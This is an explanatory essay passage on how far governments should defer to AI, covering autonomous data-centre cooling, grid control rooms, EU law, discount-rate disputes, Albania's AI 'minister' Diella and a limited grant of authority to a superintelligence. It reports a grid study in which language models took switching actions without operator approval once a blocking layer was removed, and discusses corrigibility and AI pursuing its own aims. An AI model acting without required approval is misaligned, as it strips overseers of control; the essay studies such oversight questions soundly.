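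Engineers tested the system at a live data centre by switching its recommendations on and off, and found that it consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced overhead, the energy the building uses for anything except computing, by 15%. If the servers use 100 units of energy and the whole building uses 112, cutting the overhead of 12 by 15% saves 1.8 units, or less than 2% of the building's total.

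The operators liked the savings but told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether the system could do without them. By 2018 it could. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a loop that repeats every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from the sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
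3. It discards actions that would break a safety limit or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Some are already part of this loop, and others deal with failure. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the equipment automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt. Conventional control rules serve as a backup. Operators can exit AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

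MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that Google had effectively handed control to the algorithm. The algorithm did choose the individual settings, but the operators still set its limits. They kept those limits narrow, giving up some possible savings for safety.

Savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the system with the data centres' past performance. A cold winter or new equipment could explain part of an improvement measured this way, so comparing results with the system switched on and off is a better test.

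A later experiment came closer to that standard. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar method at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and a conventional controller alternated days so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout. DeepMind, Google and the company that supplied the conventional controller also ran the experiments themselves.

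To stay within its limits, this system allowed for its own uncertainty. It accepted an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the predicted value of, say, a water temperature, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, u is the highest value allowed and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit is 10°C and the system predicts 9.2°C with an uncertainty of 0.5°C. If α is 1, the sum is 9.7 and the action passes. If α is 2, the sum is 10.2 and the system rejects it.

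The limits were harder to agree on. Small breaches were tolerable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get anyone to say how much energy a breach of a given size was worth. So even running a cooling plant involves some judgement about what matters, though a building's managers can settle it among themselves and easily revise it later.

### Control rooms

A mistake in a cooling plant affects one site, whereas a mistake on a transmission grid can black out a region, and grid operators have been more cautious. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a 2025 thesis prepared with the grid company TenneT, says that the first AI tools in transmission control rooms, such as TenneT's GridOptions, give human operators context and recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a similar role for machine learning. California's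 grid operator has been testing a language model that helps staff review planned maintenance, and its first measure of success is how much time staff save, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, offers a tool that sorts alarms and answers questions about them in plain English (EPRI, 2026).

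Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching connections elsewhere so that power takes another route, but the possibilities multiply when they consider two or three switches together. *Network Topology Optimisation*, by Britain's system operator NESO, estimates that software able to search these combinations could save £75 million a year. NESO finds that such tools are still in test environments or give control rooms limited support.

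People do not approve every action AI takes on the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators already use AI to isolate faults, and that a grid run this way acts faster than people can respond. But Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) report in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* that certified operators usually make switching decisions. They tested language models on a detailed computer model of the Greek grid, using separate software to block any action with outside effects until an operator approved it. In 1,416 runs with four language models, no such action got through without approval. When they removed the software, their main model acted without permission in all 45 runs that required it. The software had prevented the unapproved actions, and nobody knows whether similar software would restrain a superintelligence.

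Approval is also worth little if the person giving it cannot tell what the AI has done. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". An operator must also know which question the AI has answered. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) gives the example of a power-flow calculation, which works out the steady flow on each line. Even if every line is within its limits, the grid could still become unstable after a sudden fault, and detecting that risk takes a different calculation.

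### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under the Act, they should also stay aware of the tendency to rely on such output automatically, which is close to a warning against unthinking deference.

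These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in electricity supply and the other uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

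The Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that directly protects infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) assumes that AI agents running grid simulations must also have human oversight under the Act, although it is less clear that a simulation tool is a safety component. A system that recommended where a country should build power stations over the next fifteen years would probably fall outside the category, so the law would regulate it less strictly than an AI that protects a transformer.

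Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that by August 2026 no US state utility commission had specifically addressed how utilities use AI in their operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. General reliability rules still apply to generators that use AI. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, EPRI is working with more than 25 organisations, including utilities and technology companies, on a shared framework for judging AI risks and levels of autonomy.

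### What quick results can test

Google's cooling system carries out its own decisions, which is the highest of the four degrees of reliance described for the energy ministry. Yet it is one of the easiest cases of deference to justify. Nobody at the data center disputes the goal of using less energy without overheating the servers. The operators set limits that the system must stay within, and they can take back control within minutes. A bad setting does little harm, so under the earlier break-even calculation the operators can tolerate a fairly high chance of error.

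Operators also find out quickly how well the system is doing. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose a building's daily energy use varies by about 10% for reasons unrelated to the controller. After 50 days under each of two controllers, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 2 percentage points, so a 9% saving would be easy to detect. The operators can then follow the AI without understanding its predictions, because they have checked the results.

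The energy ministry cannot run its plan on alternate days, because it chooses once and the results arrive over decades. By the time anyone can judge the plan as a whole, the ministers who approved it will have retired, and the world will have changed in ways that make the original forecast hard to assess. After a few years, though, the ministry will know how well the system predicted construction costs and demand. If those predictions were accurate, it could reasonably defer more on those questions, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether the reactors will be safe in their fortieth year.

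Even when results come quickly, they cover only what people measure. Cooling towers evaporate water, so an AI rewarded only for saving electricity might use more water unless someone sets a limit. Neighbours who share the supply would then notice before the operators did. A short trial may also include no emergencies, and RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that is poorly represented in its training data.

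The test can also miss effects on other people. When RAND researchers simulated a power grid and increased the number of operators using AI, the whole grid began to perform worse. The operators with AI made unexpected moves, and those without it struggled to respond. Each operator who adopted the AI might have seen good results at first and had no reason to suspect it.

### A plan for a hundred years

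Suppose the superintelligence offers the ministry a plan that costs €100 billion now and will yield a benefit of €1,000 billion in 100 years. Everyone accepts the forecast. To compare the two sums, economists convert the later one into its value today with a discount rate, r. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)^t.

| Discount rate | Value today of €1,000 billion in 100 years | Does the plan pass? |
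|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | €249 billion | Yes |
| 2% | €138 billion | Yes |
| 3% | €52 billion | No |
| 5% | €7.6 billion | No |

The same forecast therefore supports opposite decisions depending on the discount rate, and the answer changes at about 2.3%. A better forecast would not necessarily help. At 1.4%, the plan would pass even if the true benefit were only €402 billion, less than half the forecast. At 5%, the benefit would have to exceed €13,000 billion, more than ten times the forecast. Whoever chooses the rate can therefore affect the decision more than errors of that size would.

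### Stern and Nordhaus

Economists had this argument about climate change. In 2006 the *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government, recommended large and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate, and he favoured cuts that started modestly and grew. Both men used a standard formula:

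r = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ is the amount by which a benefit counts for less each year simply because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. An extra euro is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Stern set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's figures were about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which give 5.5%. A superintelligence should be much better than people at forecasting g, the growth rate. If it persuaded both men that growth will be 2%, Stern's rate would rise to 2.1% and Nordhaus's would stay at 5.5%. They would still disagree about the ministry's plan, which is worth about €125 billion at Stern's new rate and less than €5 billion at Nordhaus's.

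Stern's ρ also rests partly on a factual estimate. He thought that future people's welfare should count as much as ours, and he discounted it only for the chance that humanity would go extinct first. A rate of 0.1% a year implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction over a century, and a superintelligence might be able to correct that estimate. But a better estimate would not settle whether it is reasonable for people to care more about their own children than about strangers in the next century.

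Nordhaus wanted a discount rate that matched the returns people earn on investments, which is a stronger argument than impatience. If €100 billion can earn 5% a year, it will grow to about €13,000 billion in a century, and future people would presumably prefer that to the plan's €1,000 billion. The available returns are a factual matter. But the comparison works only if somebody invests the money, leaves it alone for a hundred years and passes it on to the people who would have benefited from the plan. If the ministry would spend the money on tax cuts instead, the return it could have earned is no reason to reject the plan.

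A ministry that compromises between discount rates of 1.4% and 5% still has to choose what to average. If it averages the rates, it gets 3.2%, at which the plan is worth about €43 billion and fails. If it averages the plan's values at the two rates, €249 billion and €7.6 billion, it gets about €128 billion and the plan passes. The economist Martin Weitzman argued for averaging the values when people are unsure which rate will turn out to be right. But when people disagree about what they owe to later generations, no future rate will show which side is right, and either method of averaging favours one side.

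### The price of a blackout, and who pays it

Deciding how reliable the grid should be involves a similar choice. Suppose a reserve gas plant would cost €60 million a year and prevent an average shortfall of 5,000 megawatt-hours a year. The plant is worth building if avoiding a megawatt-hour of blackout is worth more than €12,000. A superintelligence could predict the shortfall precisely, but the ministry would still need a price for each megawatt-hour lost, which planners call the value of lost load.

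Planners usually estimate that price by surveying customers or by calculating what businesses would lose. In surveys, people tend to demand far more to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one, so the wording of the question can decide whether the plant gets built. The amount people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A wealthy household might offer €50 to avoid an evening without power, while a poorer one with a sick child at home can offer only €5. A planner who relied on those offers would cut off the poorer household first.

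RAND raises a related worry, that an AI might divert power from older, less efficient homes if this improved the grid's performance. An AI could do this without malice or faulty data if its goal was measured only in megawatt-hours and didn't account for who lost power.

The total can also hide who loses from the coastal power stations. Suppose they save 10 million city residents €50 a year each, and cost each of 2,000 villagers the equivalent of €20,000 a year in lost property value, noise and worry. The country gains €500 million and loses €40 million. The city residents could compensate the villagers in full for €4 each a year and keep the other €46. A superintelligence could work this out and even design the payments. But a plan can pass a cost-benefit test even if the winners never compensate the losers, because the test requires only that they could. Some villagers may also think no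 payment would make it right to put reactors beside their homes without their agreement.

### Could it reason better about values?

The discounting dispute gives some support to Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could also reason better about ethics. In 2007 the economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that, in a simple economy where investments earn 4% a year, Stern's choices of ρ and η would require people to save 97.5% of everything they produce. Few people believe the present generation owes its successors that much. Dasgupta revealed this implication by calculation alone, without new facts about the climate.

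A superintelligence could presumably find many more such problems. It might notice that the ministry discounts climate damage at 5% but the cost of storing nuclear waste at 1.4%, and ask officials why the rates differ. Officials would make better decisions if they had to explain the difference.

But someone troubled by Dasgupta's result could raise ρ, raise η or accept that people should save much more than they do. Careful reasoning rules out some combinations of values, but several remain. One of these may be correct, and a superintelligence may know which, but its success with cooling plants would be no evidence that it does. Operators trust the cooling system because they can see the energy readings, whereas no reading will ever show that 1.4% was the right discount rate.

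People could still judge the AI's arguments. If it explained why future generations deserve equal weight and the ministry was convinced, the ministry would be agreeing with the AI rather than deferring to it. If the ministry followed the AI even though nobody found the explanation convincing, it would be spending its citizens' money on a view about future generations that none of them held.

### Speeding up AI for the sake of the climate

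Some enthusiasts want to develop superintelligence faster because they expect it to solve climate change, even if building it uses a great deal of energy. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who listed "fixing the climate" among its expected achievements. The chapter objects that a superintelligence's answer could come too late, and that nobody knows how to build one or how to get there from current systems. Rapid progress in AI since the chapter's sources appeared has weakened these objections but not removed them.

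The argument for acceleration is also weaker because, even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, going faster only brings its benefits forward by a few years, so only the benefits from those years should be counted. Suppose acceleration adds 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and brings superintelligence forward by three years, and that the system would cut emissions by 2 billion tonnes a year more than people would manage without it. If all goes well, acceleration avoids 6 billion tonnes, so it lowers emissions on average as long as the chance of success is above one in six. If it gains only six months, it avoids at most 1 billion tonnes, which would only offset the emissions it added.

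With optimistic figures, the argument works as far as carbon is concerned. But it leaves out what else people might do with those three years, including checking whether the system is aligned. A country that wants lower emissions can also use the AI it already has. Google's savings came from a specialised system that could only run cooling equipment, so they are a reason to install more systems like it.

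The energy ministry already knows how to build nuclear stations, wind farms and transmission lines, but it has difficulty paying for them, getting permission and persuading people to live beside them. A superintelligence might make some of these problems easier, for example by inventing a source of clean electricity so cheap that coal plants close without a political fight. People would still have to agree to any mines, factories and new power lines the invention required.

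Cheap clean energy might not reduce the damage as much as people hope. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent systems that serve the market perfectly, in a world where firms compete to grow and governments hardly interfere. He expects an extreme rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes production cheaper, so firms produce more. If a new process halves the energy needed for each product but firms make three times as many, energy use rises by 50%. Even nuclear fusion would eventually reach a limit, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Using a hundred times as much, from fusion, would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

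Pueyo's scenario removes nearly all political and technical constraints, so it is not a forecast, and a government could limit the rebound with taxes or caps on energy use. That choice is part of a dispute about goals. Supporters of degrowth, whom Pueyo sides with, want a smaller economy with more sharing and less consumption, while their opponents want growth with cleaner technology. If a superintelligence produced a plan for each side that would stabilise the climate by the same date, the ministry would still have to choose between a country with more flights and larger homes and one with shorter working weeks. The ministry's instruction to solve climate change would not specify which the machine should prefer.

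## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Once the energy ministry has chosen its sites, it must hire companies to build the power stations. Governments usually do this by tender. They publish what they want, companies submit bids, and officials pick a winner using criteria set in advance. A dishonest official can steer the contract to a friend at almost any stage. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would take over this work from officials. Diella is far from superintelligent, and a year later officials were still developing the system meant to handle tenders. But Albania's government has had to say who controls such a system and who is responsible for it, and its position on both has changed.

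### From website assistant to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. Diella helps people apply for official documents. Albanians used to bribe officials to issue documents quickly, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, so the online service removed one opportunity for corruption.

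On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), and help make them completely free of corruption. A week later the government showed parliament a recorded video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

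The president's decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and a lawyer told DW that it provides no basis for an AI minister. Diella also has no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

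Rama has also described a smaller role for Diella. In February 2026, the Spanish newspaper El País quoted him in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. He said Diella would process data and give quick answers, which it could do better than people. This is hard to reconcile with Diella awarding every tender. If officials make the final decisions, Diella is advising them, and the promise of clean tenders again depends on the officials' honesty.

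In practice, Diella was doing neither job. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had any real part in decisions, and the government had not disclosed its training data, its code or who supervised it. Rama said in Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* that by May 2026 experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system and the World Bank had approved them. The government was only then ready to start building the system.

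In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was "still in development", according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

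The original announcement suggested the third or fourth of the four degrees of reliance described for the energy ministry, in which the system's choice binds officials or the system carries it out. Rama's other statement suggested the first or second. A year after the announcement, nobody had shown that officials even consulted Diella on tenders. Rama says more companies are winning contracts relative to the number of tenders. The government had not yet built the system when he said this, so the change he describes is not evidence for AI procurement, even if it is a sign of fairer competition.

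### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that they had placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. They allege that senior officials rigged the agency's tenders in favour of a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

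These are allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted anyone. The investigation was continuing in November, when the former director reported to prosecutors under a court order, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay) found no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself.

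The investigation weakens the reason for trusting Diella, though it doesn't show that the system itself is corrupt. Rama presented Diella as a way round dishonest officials, and prosecutors now suspect the officials who were running it. AKSHI is also under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times points out, so Diella is no more independent of the government than AKSHI is.

Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, finds it encouraging that the government had not interfered in the investigation, according to a New York Times article that Alfapress reprinted. He also told El País that it was too early to judge Diella, which is fair. But human prosecutors brought the alleged scheme to light, and Albania would have needed them with or without an AI minister.

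### Central purchasing and a second system

In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. Ministries no longer run their own tenders, and a specialised state purchasing body handles them. According to Albeu, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each company so that bidders do not have to collect the same paperwork every time. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that a video shown at the presentation describes Diella's task as to "contribute" to transforming procurement, a much narrower role than awarding every contract.

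Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will focus on a range of procurement processes. He expects the two systems together to have much more control over the process. A second system could catch the first one's mistakes, but it would be a poor check on corruption if the same people ran both and gave them the same data.

More importantly, he promised that losing bidders will be able to follow the process and check every page by hand. Albeu reports that he acknowledged this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning" and said the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen. If the government keeps this promise, companies won't have to simply trust the system about who should win.

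### A minister without cousins

Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. He said in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) that Diella "has no cousins", needs no salary and has no personal interests. He has also said that technology doesn't accept coffees or fear reprisals.

This argument has some merit. An official who rejects a cousin's bid may anger his family, and one who rejects a gangster's bid may face much worse. Software faces neither kind of pressure. It can also apply the same rule to every bid, while an official with more discretion has more room to do favours. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, in the McGill International Review, makes this case for standard procedures and quotes Hoxhaj's view that the idea is "worth exploring".

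But somebody has to tell the software what counts as a good bid. Suppose two companies want to build a substation. Company A offers to do it for €10 million and has 5 years' experience. Company B asks for €12 million and has 20 years' experience. The software gives each bid a score of

wP + (1 − w)E,

where w is the weight on price. P is the lowest price offered as a percentage of the bidder's own price, and E is the bidder's experience as a percentage of the most experienced bidder's. Company A therefore gets 100 for price and 25 for experience, and Company B gets about 83 and 100.

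| Weight on price | Company A's score | Company B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5 | 85 | A |
| 70% | 77.5 | 88.3 | B |

Company A wins if the weight on price is above about 82%, and Company B wins if it is lower. Both weights are easy to defend, since a substation should be cheap and its builder should be competent. An official whose cousin owns Company B could therefore choose 70%, and the software would award the cousin the contract even though it applied the criteria correctly. The official could also require 15 years' experience, which would exclude Company A before any scoring began. Publishing the criteria before the bids arrive helps, but an official in a small country can often guess who will bid.

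Impartial scoring doesn't protect the bidders either. If the prosecutors are right about the kidnapping, the criminals pressured a competitor. An AI can't choose a bid that a company was too frightened to submit, though it might detect that companies kept withdrawing from tenders that the same rival went on to win.

The people who run the software have even more ways to influence it. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system nobody can audit would make collusion safer for a government, because a change to the code or training data could favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. He doesn't accuse Rama of planning this. Such a change would leave a trace if an independent body kept copies of the code and data, but the fear is reasonable if the agency that can change the system also keeps the only records. Even honest operators could go wrong by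 training the system on past awards, since it might learn to treat the results of rigged tenders as normal. Outsiders could also interfere, and Shala (2025) warns in *Diella* that a system central to procurement would be a prime target for cyberattacks.

A single system also concentrates the risk of corruption. Suppose a country has 200 procurement officials who handle equal shares of its tenders, and 5% of the officials are corrupt. About 5% of tenders are then at risk. If one team instead runs a single system for the whole country and has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the average risk is the same. But if that team is corrupt, every tender is at risk, and investigators have no honest offices to compare its results with. However, if inspectors are given access, they can examine one system much more thoroughly than they can watch 200 officials.

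The manual checks Rama promised would deal with some of these problems. Company A could recalculate the scores and discover a false figure or an altered document. Recalculating would not reveal a problem with the 70% weight itself, so the company would also need to know who chose that weight, when and why. The software may reduce officials' discretion over individual bids, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and fewer people may hold that power.

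### Who answers for an award

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped commit fraud: "The programmer?" The decree makes Rama responsible for setting up Diella and for its functioning, but the government has not named anyone as legally responsible for its decisions, according to El País (Uruguay). Similarly, a hospital director can be responsible for how the hospital works but not for every diagnosis. The opposition Democratic Party brought the question of responsibility before the Constitutional Court.

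Prosecutors can accuse a human minister, a court can suspend her, and she can defend herself, as happened recently in Albania. El País reports that prosecutors accused Rama's deputy, who was also the minister for infrastructure and energy, of violating equality in public tenders, and that the Constitutional Court barred her from carrying out her duties in February 2026. The process did not run smoothly, as Rama criticised the ruling and refused to let parliament lift her immunity.

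The law could avoid a gap in accountability by holding the official who signs a contract responsible for it, whatever software helped to choose the winner, just as it would if he had used a spreadsheet. That is fair only if he can check the recommendation and refuse it. Otherwise he would take the blame for a choice he did not make. Shala argues that the government should have created a legal basis for Diella's actions before appointing it. That would have been the time to settle who is responsible.

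European law may not settle the question for Albania. The EU's AI Act does not list awarding public contracts among its high-risk uses, although DW and the McGill International Review both describe systems like Diella as high-risk under the Act. Albania is a candidate for EU membership and is not yet bound by the Act.

### From Diella to a superintelligence

A superintelligence could probably detect rigged criteria, false invoices and suspicious withdrawals far better than any official. Diella's slow start is not evidence of how well such a system would run a tender. The accusations against AKSHI concern what people allegedly did, so they aren't evidence about machines either.

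The difference between announced and actual authority does carry over to a superintelligent AI, because it depends on governments rather than on the AI's ability. A government can gain publicity by exaggerating what its AI does. In 2023, Romania presented an AI adviser called Ion in a live conversation with the prime minister, which later turned out to have been staged, as Kayser-Bril recounts. With a superintelligence, governments might be more tempted to exaggerate how much humans decide. An energy minister could truthfully say that she made every final decision, even if she had accepted all of the system's last 500 recommendations and had nobody left who could evaluate the next one. In either case, the job title is a poor guide to who holds authority. It is more useful to ask who signs the contracts, how often they reject the system's choice and what happens when they do.

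Diella is only partly comparable to a superintelligent AI when it comes to control by operators. AKSHI can change Diella at any time, and people who worry about superintelligence usually want its operators to have the same power. They call a system corrigible if it readily accepts correction, restriction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. But a system that accepts every correction will also accept corrupt ones, and letting it decide which to accept risks its refusing honest ones. One remedy is to divide the power to change the system among people who do not answer to one another, so that an agency like AKSHI could not change it alone.

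The argument that an AI has no cousins to favour is weaker for a superintelligence than for Diella. Having no family rules out one motive for favouritism, but a superintelligence could have aims of its own and would need electricity to pursue them. If the energy ministry let it choose who builds the power stations, it might have a larger stake in the result than any official's relatives would.

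## A limited grant of authority to a superintelligence

Before Albania had settled who would control Diella, it announced that the system would award contracts. A more careful government could write the limits first. Its parliament might give a superintelligence binding authority over only power stations and the grid, keep the right to overrule it, and make the grant expire unless a later vote renewed it.

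Tony Rost, who heads an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, examines this kind of arrangement in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a preprint from April 2026. He does not recommend it. It has to meet five conditions:

1. An AI system far more capable than any person or institution, across a broad range of the subjects governments deal with, holds a defined office.
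2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the office.
5. The office continues only if people reauthorise it at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, since no constitution would help much if the system pursued its own aims. The failures he finds would therefore remain even if engineers had largely solved alignment.

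For the energy ministry, this would be the third degree of reliance: the system's choice of site would bind officials unless parliament stepped in.

### Six tests

Rost takes six tests from political theory and AI safety research and applies them to the arrangement.

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the system have a right to make binding decisions, as well as skill at making them? | Fails; needs new theory |
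| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it justify itself and penalise failure? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs effectively contest its decisions? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't decide well? | Fails; better design might help |
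| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails; better design might help |

Resilience fails when one system makes the decisions, because an error, such as misjudging how transformers behave in extreme heat, is repeated in every region at once. Subsidiarity also fails, because if a machine is better at nearly everything, people can argue that nearly every problem is beyond the lower levels of government. Governments have faced similar problems and already have partial remedies, such as backup institutions and courts that police the boundaries between levels.

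The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. Theories of both assume that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds, so citizens can follow a justification or recognise an abuse. Rost thinks philosophers have never had to defend this assumption because it has always been true.

A critic could call the tests rigged, since they come from democratic theory and a ruler nobody understands is bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, for example, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. The tests can therefore distinguish between human institutions, but a superintelligence might still have had no chance of passing the tests of legitimacy and non-domination, because they require people to understand it and Rost's first condition nearly rules that out.

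He would also reject a proposal that fails any one of the six tests, though he admits that existing institutions don't fully pass them all. If countries tolerate imperfect central banks, some failures must be drawbacks to weigh against a proposal's benefits.

### Why officials should obey

The original argument for deference lacked a premise about who may rule, which Joseph Raz's theory of authority could supply. On Rost's account of the theory, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. A grid engineer, for example, already has a reason to prevent blackouts. If she prevents more of them by obeying the AI than by using her own judgement, its orders have authority over her. She must be able to judge the AI's record, but she doesn't have to understand its orders.

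Raz's argument is the strongest case for a limited grant, because it explains why skill could matter to the right to decide and why that right would have limits. The system would have no authority over questions on which its record was poor or unknown, and it could not create new obligations through skill alone. The engineer has a reason to keep the lights on, but it is less obvious that a villager has a reason to live beside a reactor so that people in the cities can pay €50 a year less. If she doesn't, the argument gives the system no authority over her, however well it predicts electricity prices.

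The philosopher David Estlund objects that expertise doesn't give someone authority over others, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat and still have no right to make you eat it. A defender of the grant can reply that the system's authority comes from its appointment by parliament, not from its expertise. That reply is a good one as long as parliament can really withdraw the appointment. If it can't, future voters have no say in whether the system governs them, and its authority over them rests on its expertise after all.

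Robert Dahl, a political scientist, criticised guardianship, the rule of people who supposedly know better. As Rost summarises him, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no identifiable group had shown the required competence. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but its virtue would still be in doubt because engineers could be wrong about its alignment. Even if they were right, the AI would be managing adults' affairs for their own good, as a guardian does for a ward. That objection cannot rely on Dahl's doubts about competence, and its force depends on how much people value running their own affairs.

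### Hidden reasons and reasons nobody could follow

Many political philosophers also demand public justification. In John Rawls's version, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those who use that power must also offer reasons that citizens can assess. A superintelligence might fail to offer such reasons because its reasoning was hidden or no human could follow it.

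Courts have already dealt with hidden reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let it determine sentences. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so people with relevant training could have understood it if the company had disclosed it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might also reveal the reasoning of more complicated models.

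Disclosing all of a superintelligence's reasoning wouldn't help if people couldn't follow it. Rost contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult but which a diligent reader can follow because the judge and the reader think in broadly the same way. He expects much of a superintelligence's reasoning to be beyond any reader. He argues that limiting it to reasoning people can follow would remove the advantage that made it worth appointing.

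That last step does not follow, because an answer can be much harder to find than to check. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but most could confirm with a pencil that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a superintelligence might use a method nobody understands to search billions of ways to reroute power, and engineers could then use ordinary software to confirm that its choice keeps every line within its limits. They could justify the choice to the public without explaining the search.

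No such check exists for the claim that the coast is the best place for reactors over the next forty years. The grant could therefore give the system binding authority only over questions whose answers people can verify. Rost similarly suggests limiting the system's domain to areas where people can judge results. He also accepts that if its reasoning turned out to be merely hidden, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

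### What keeps a central bank in check

Central banks are the most encouraging precedent. Elected politicians are often tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many countries leave interest rates to independent experts. Most legislators couldn't do these experts' job but can still hold them to account. The bank has a public inflation target, its leaders explain their decisions to the legislature, and politicians can eventually replace them. Each of these checks would work differently if the expert were a superintelligence.

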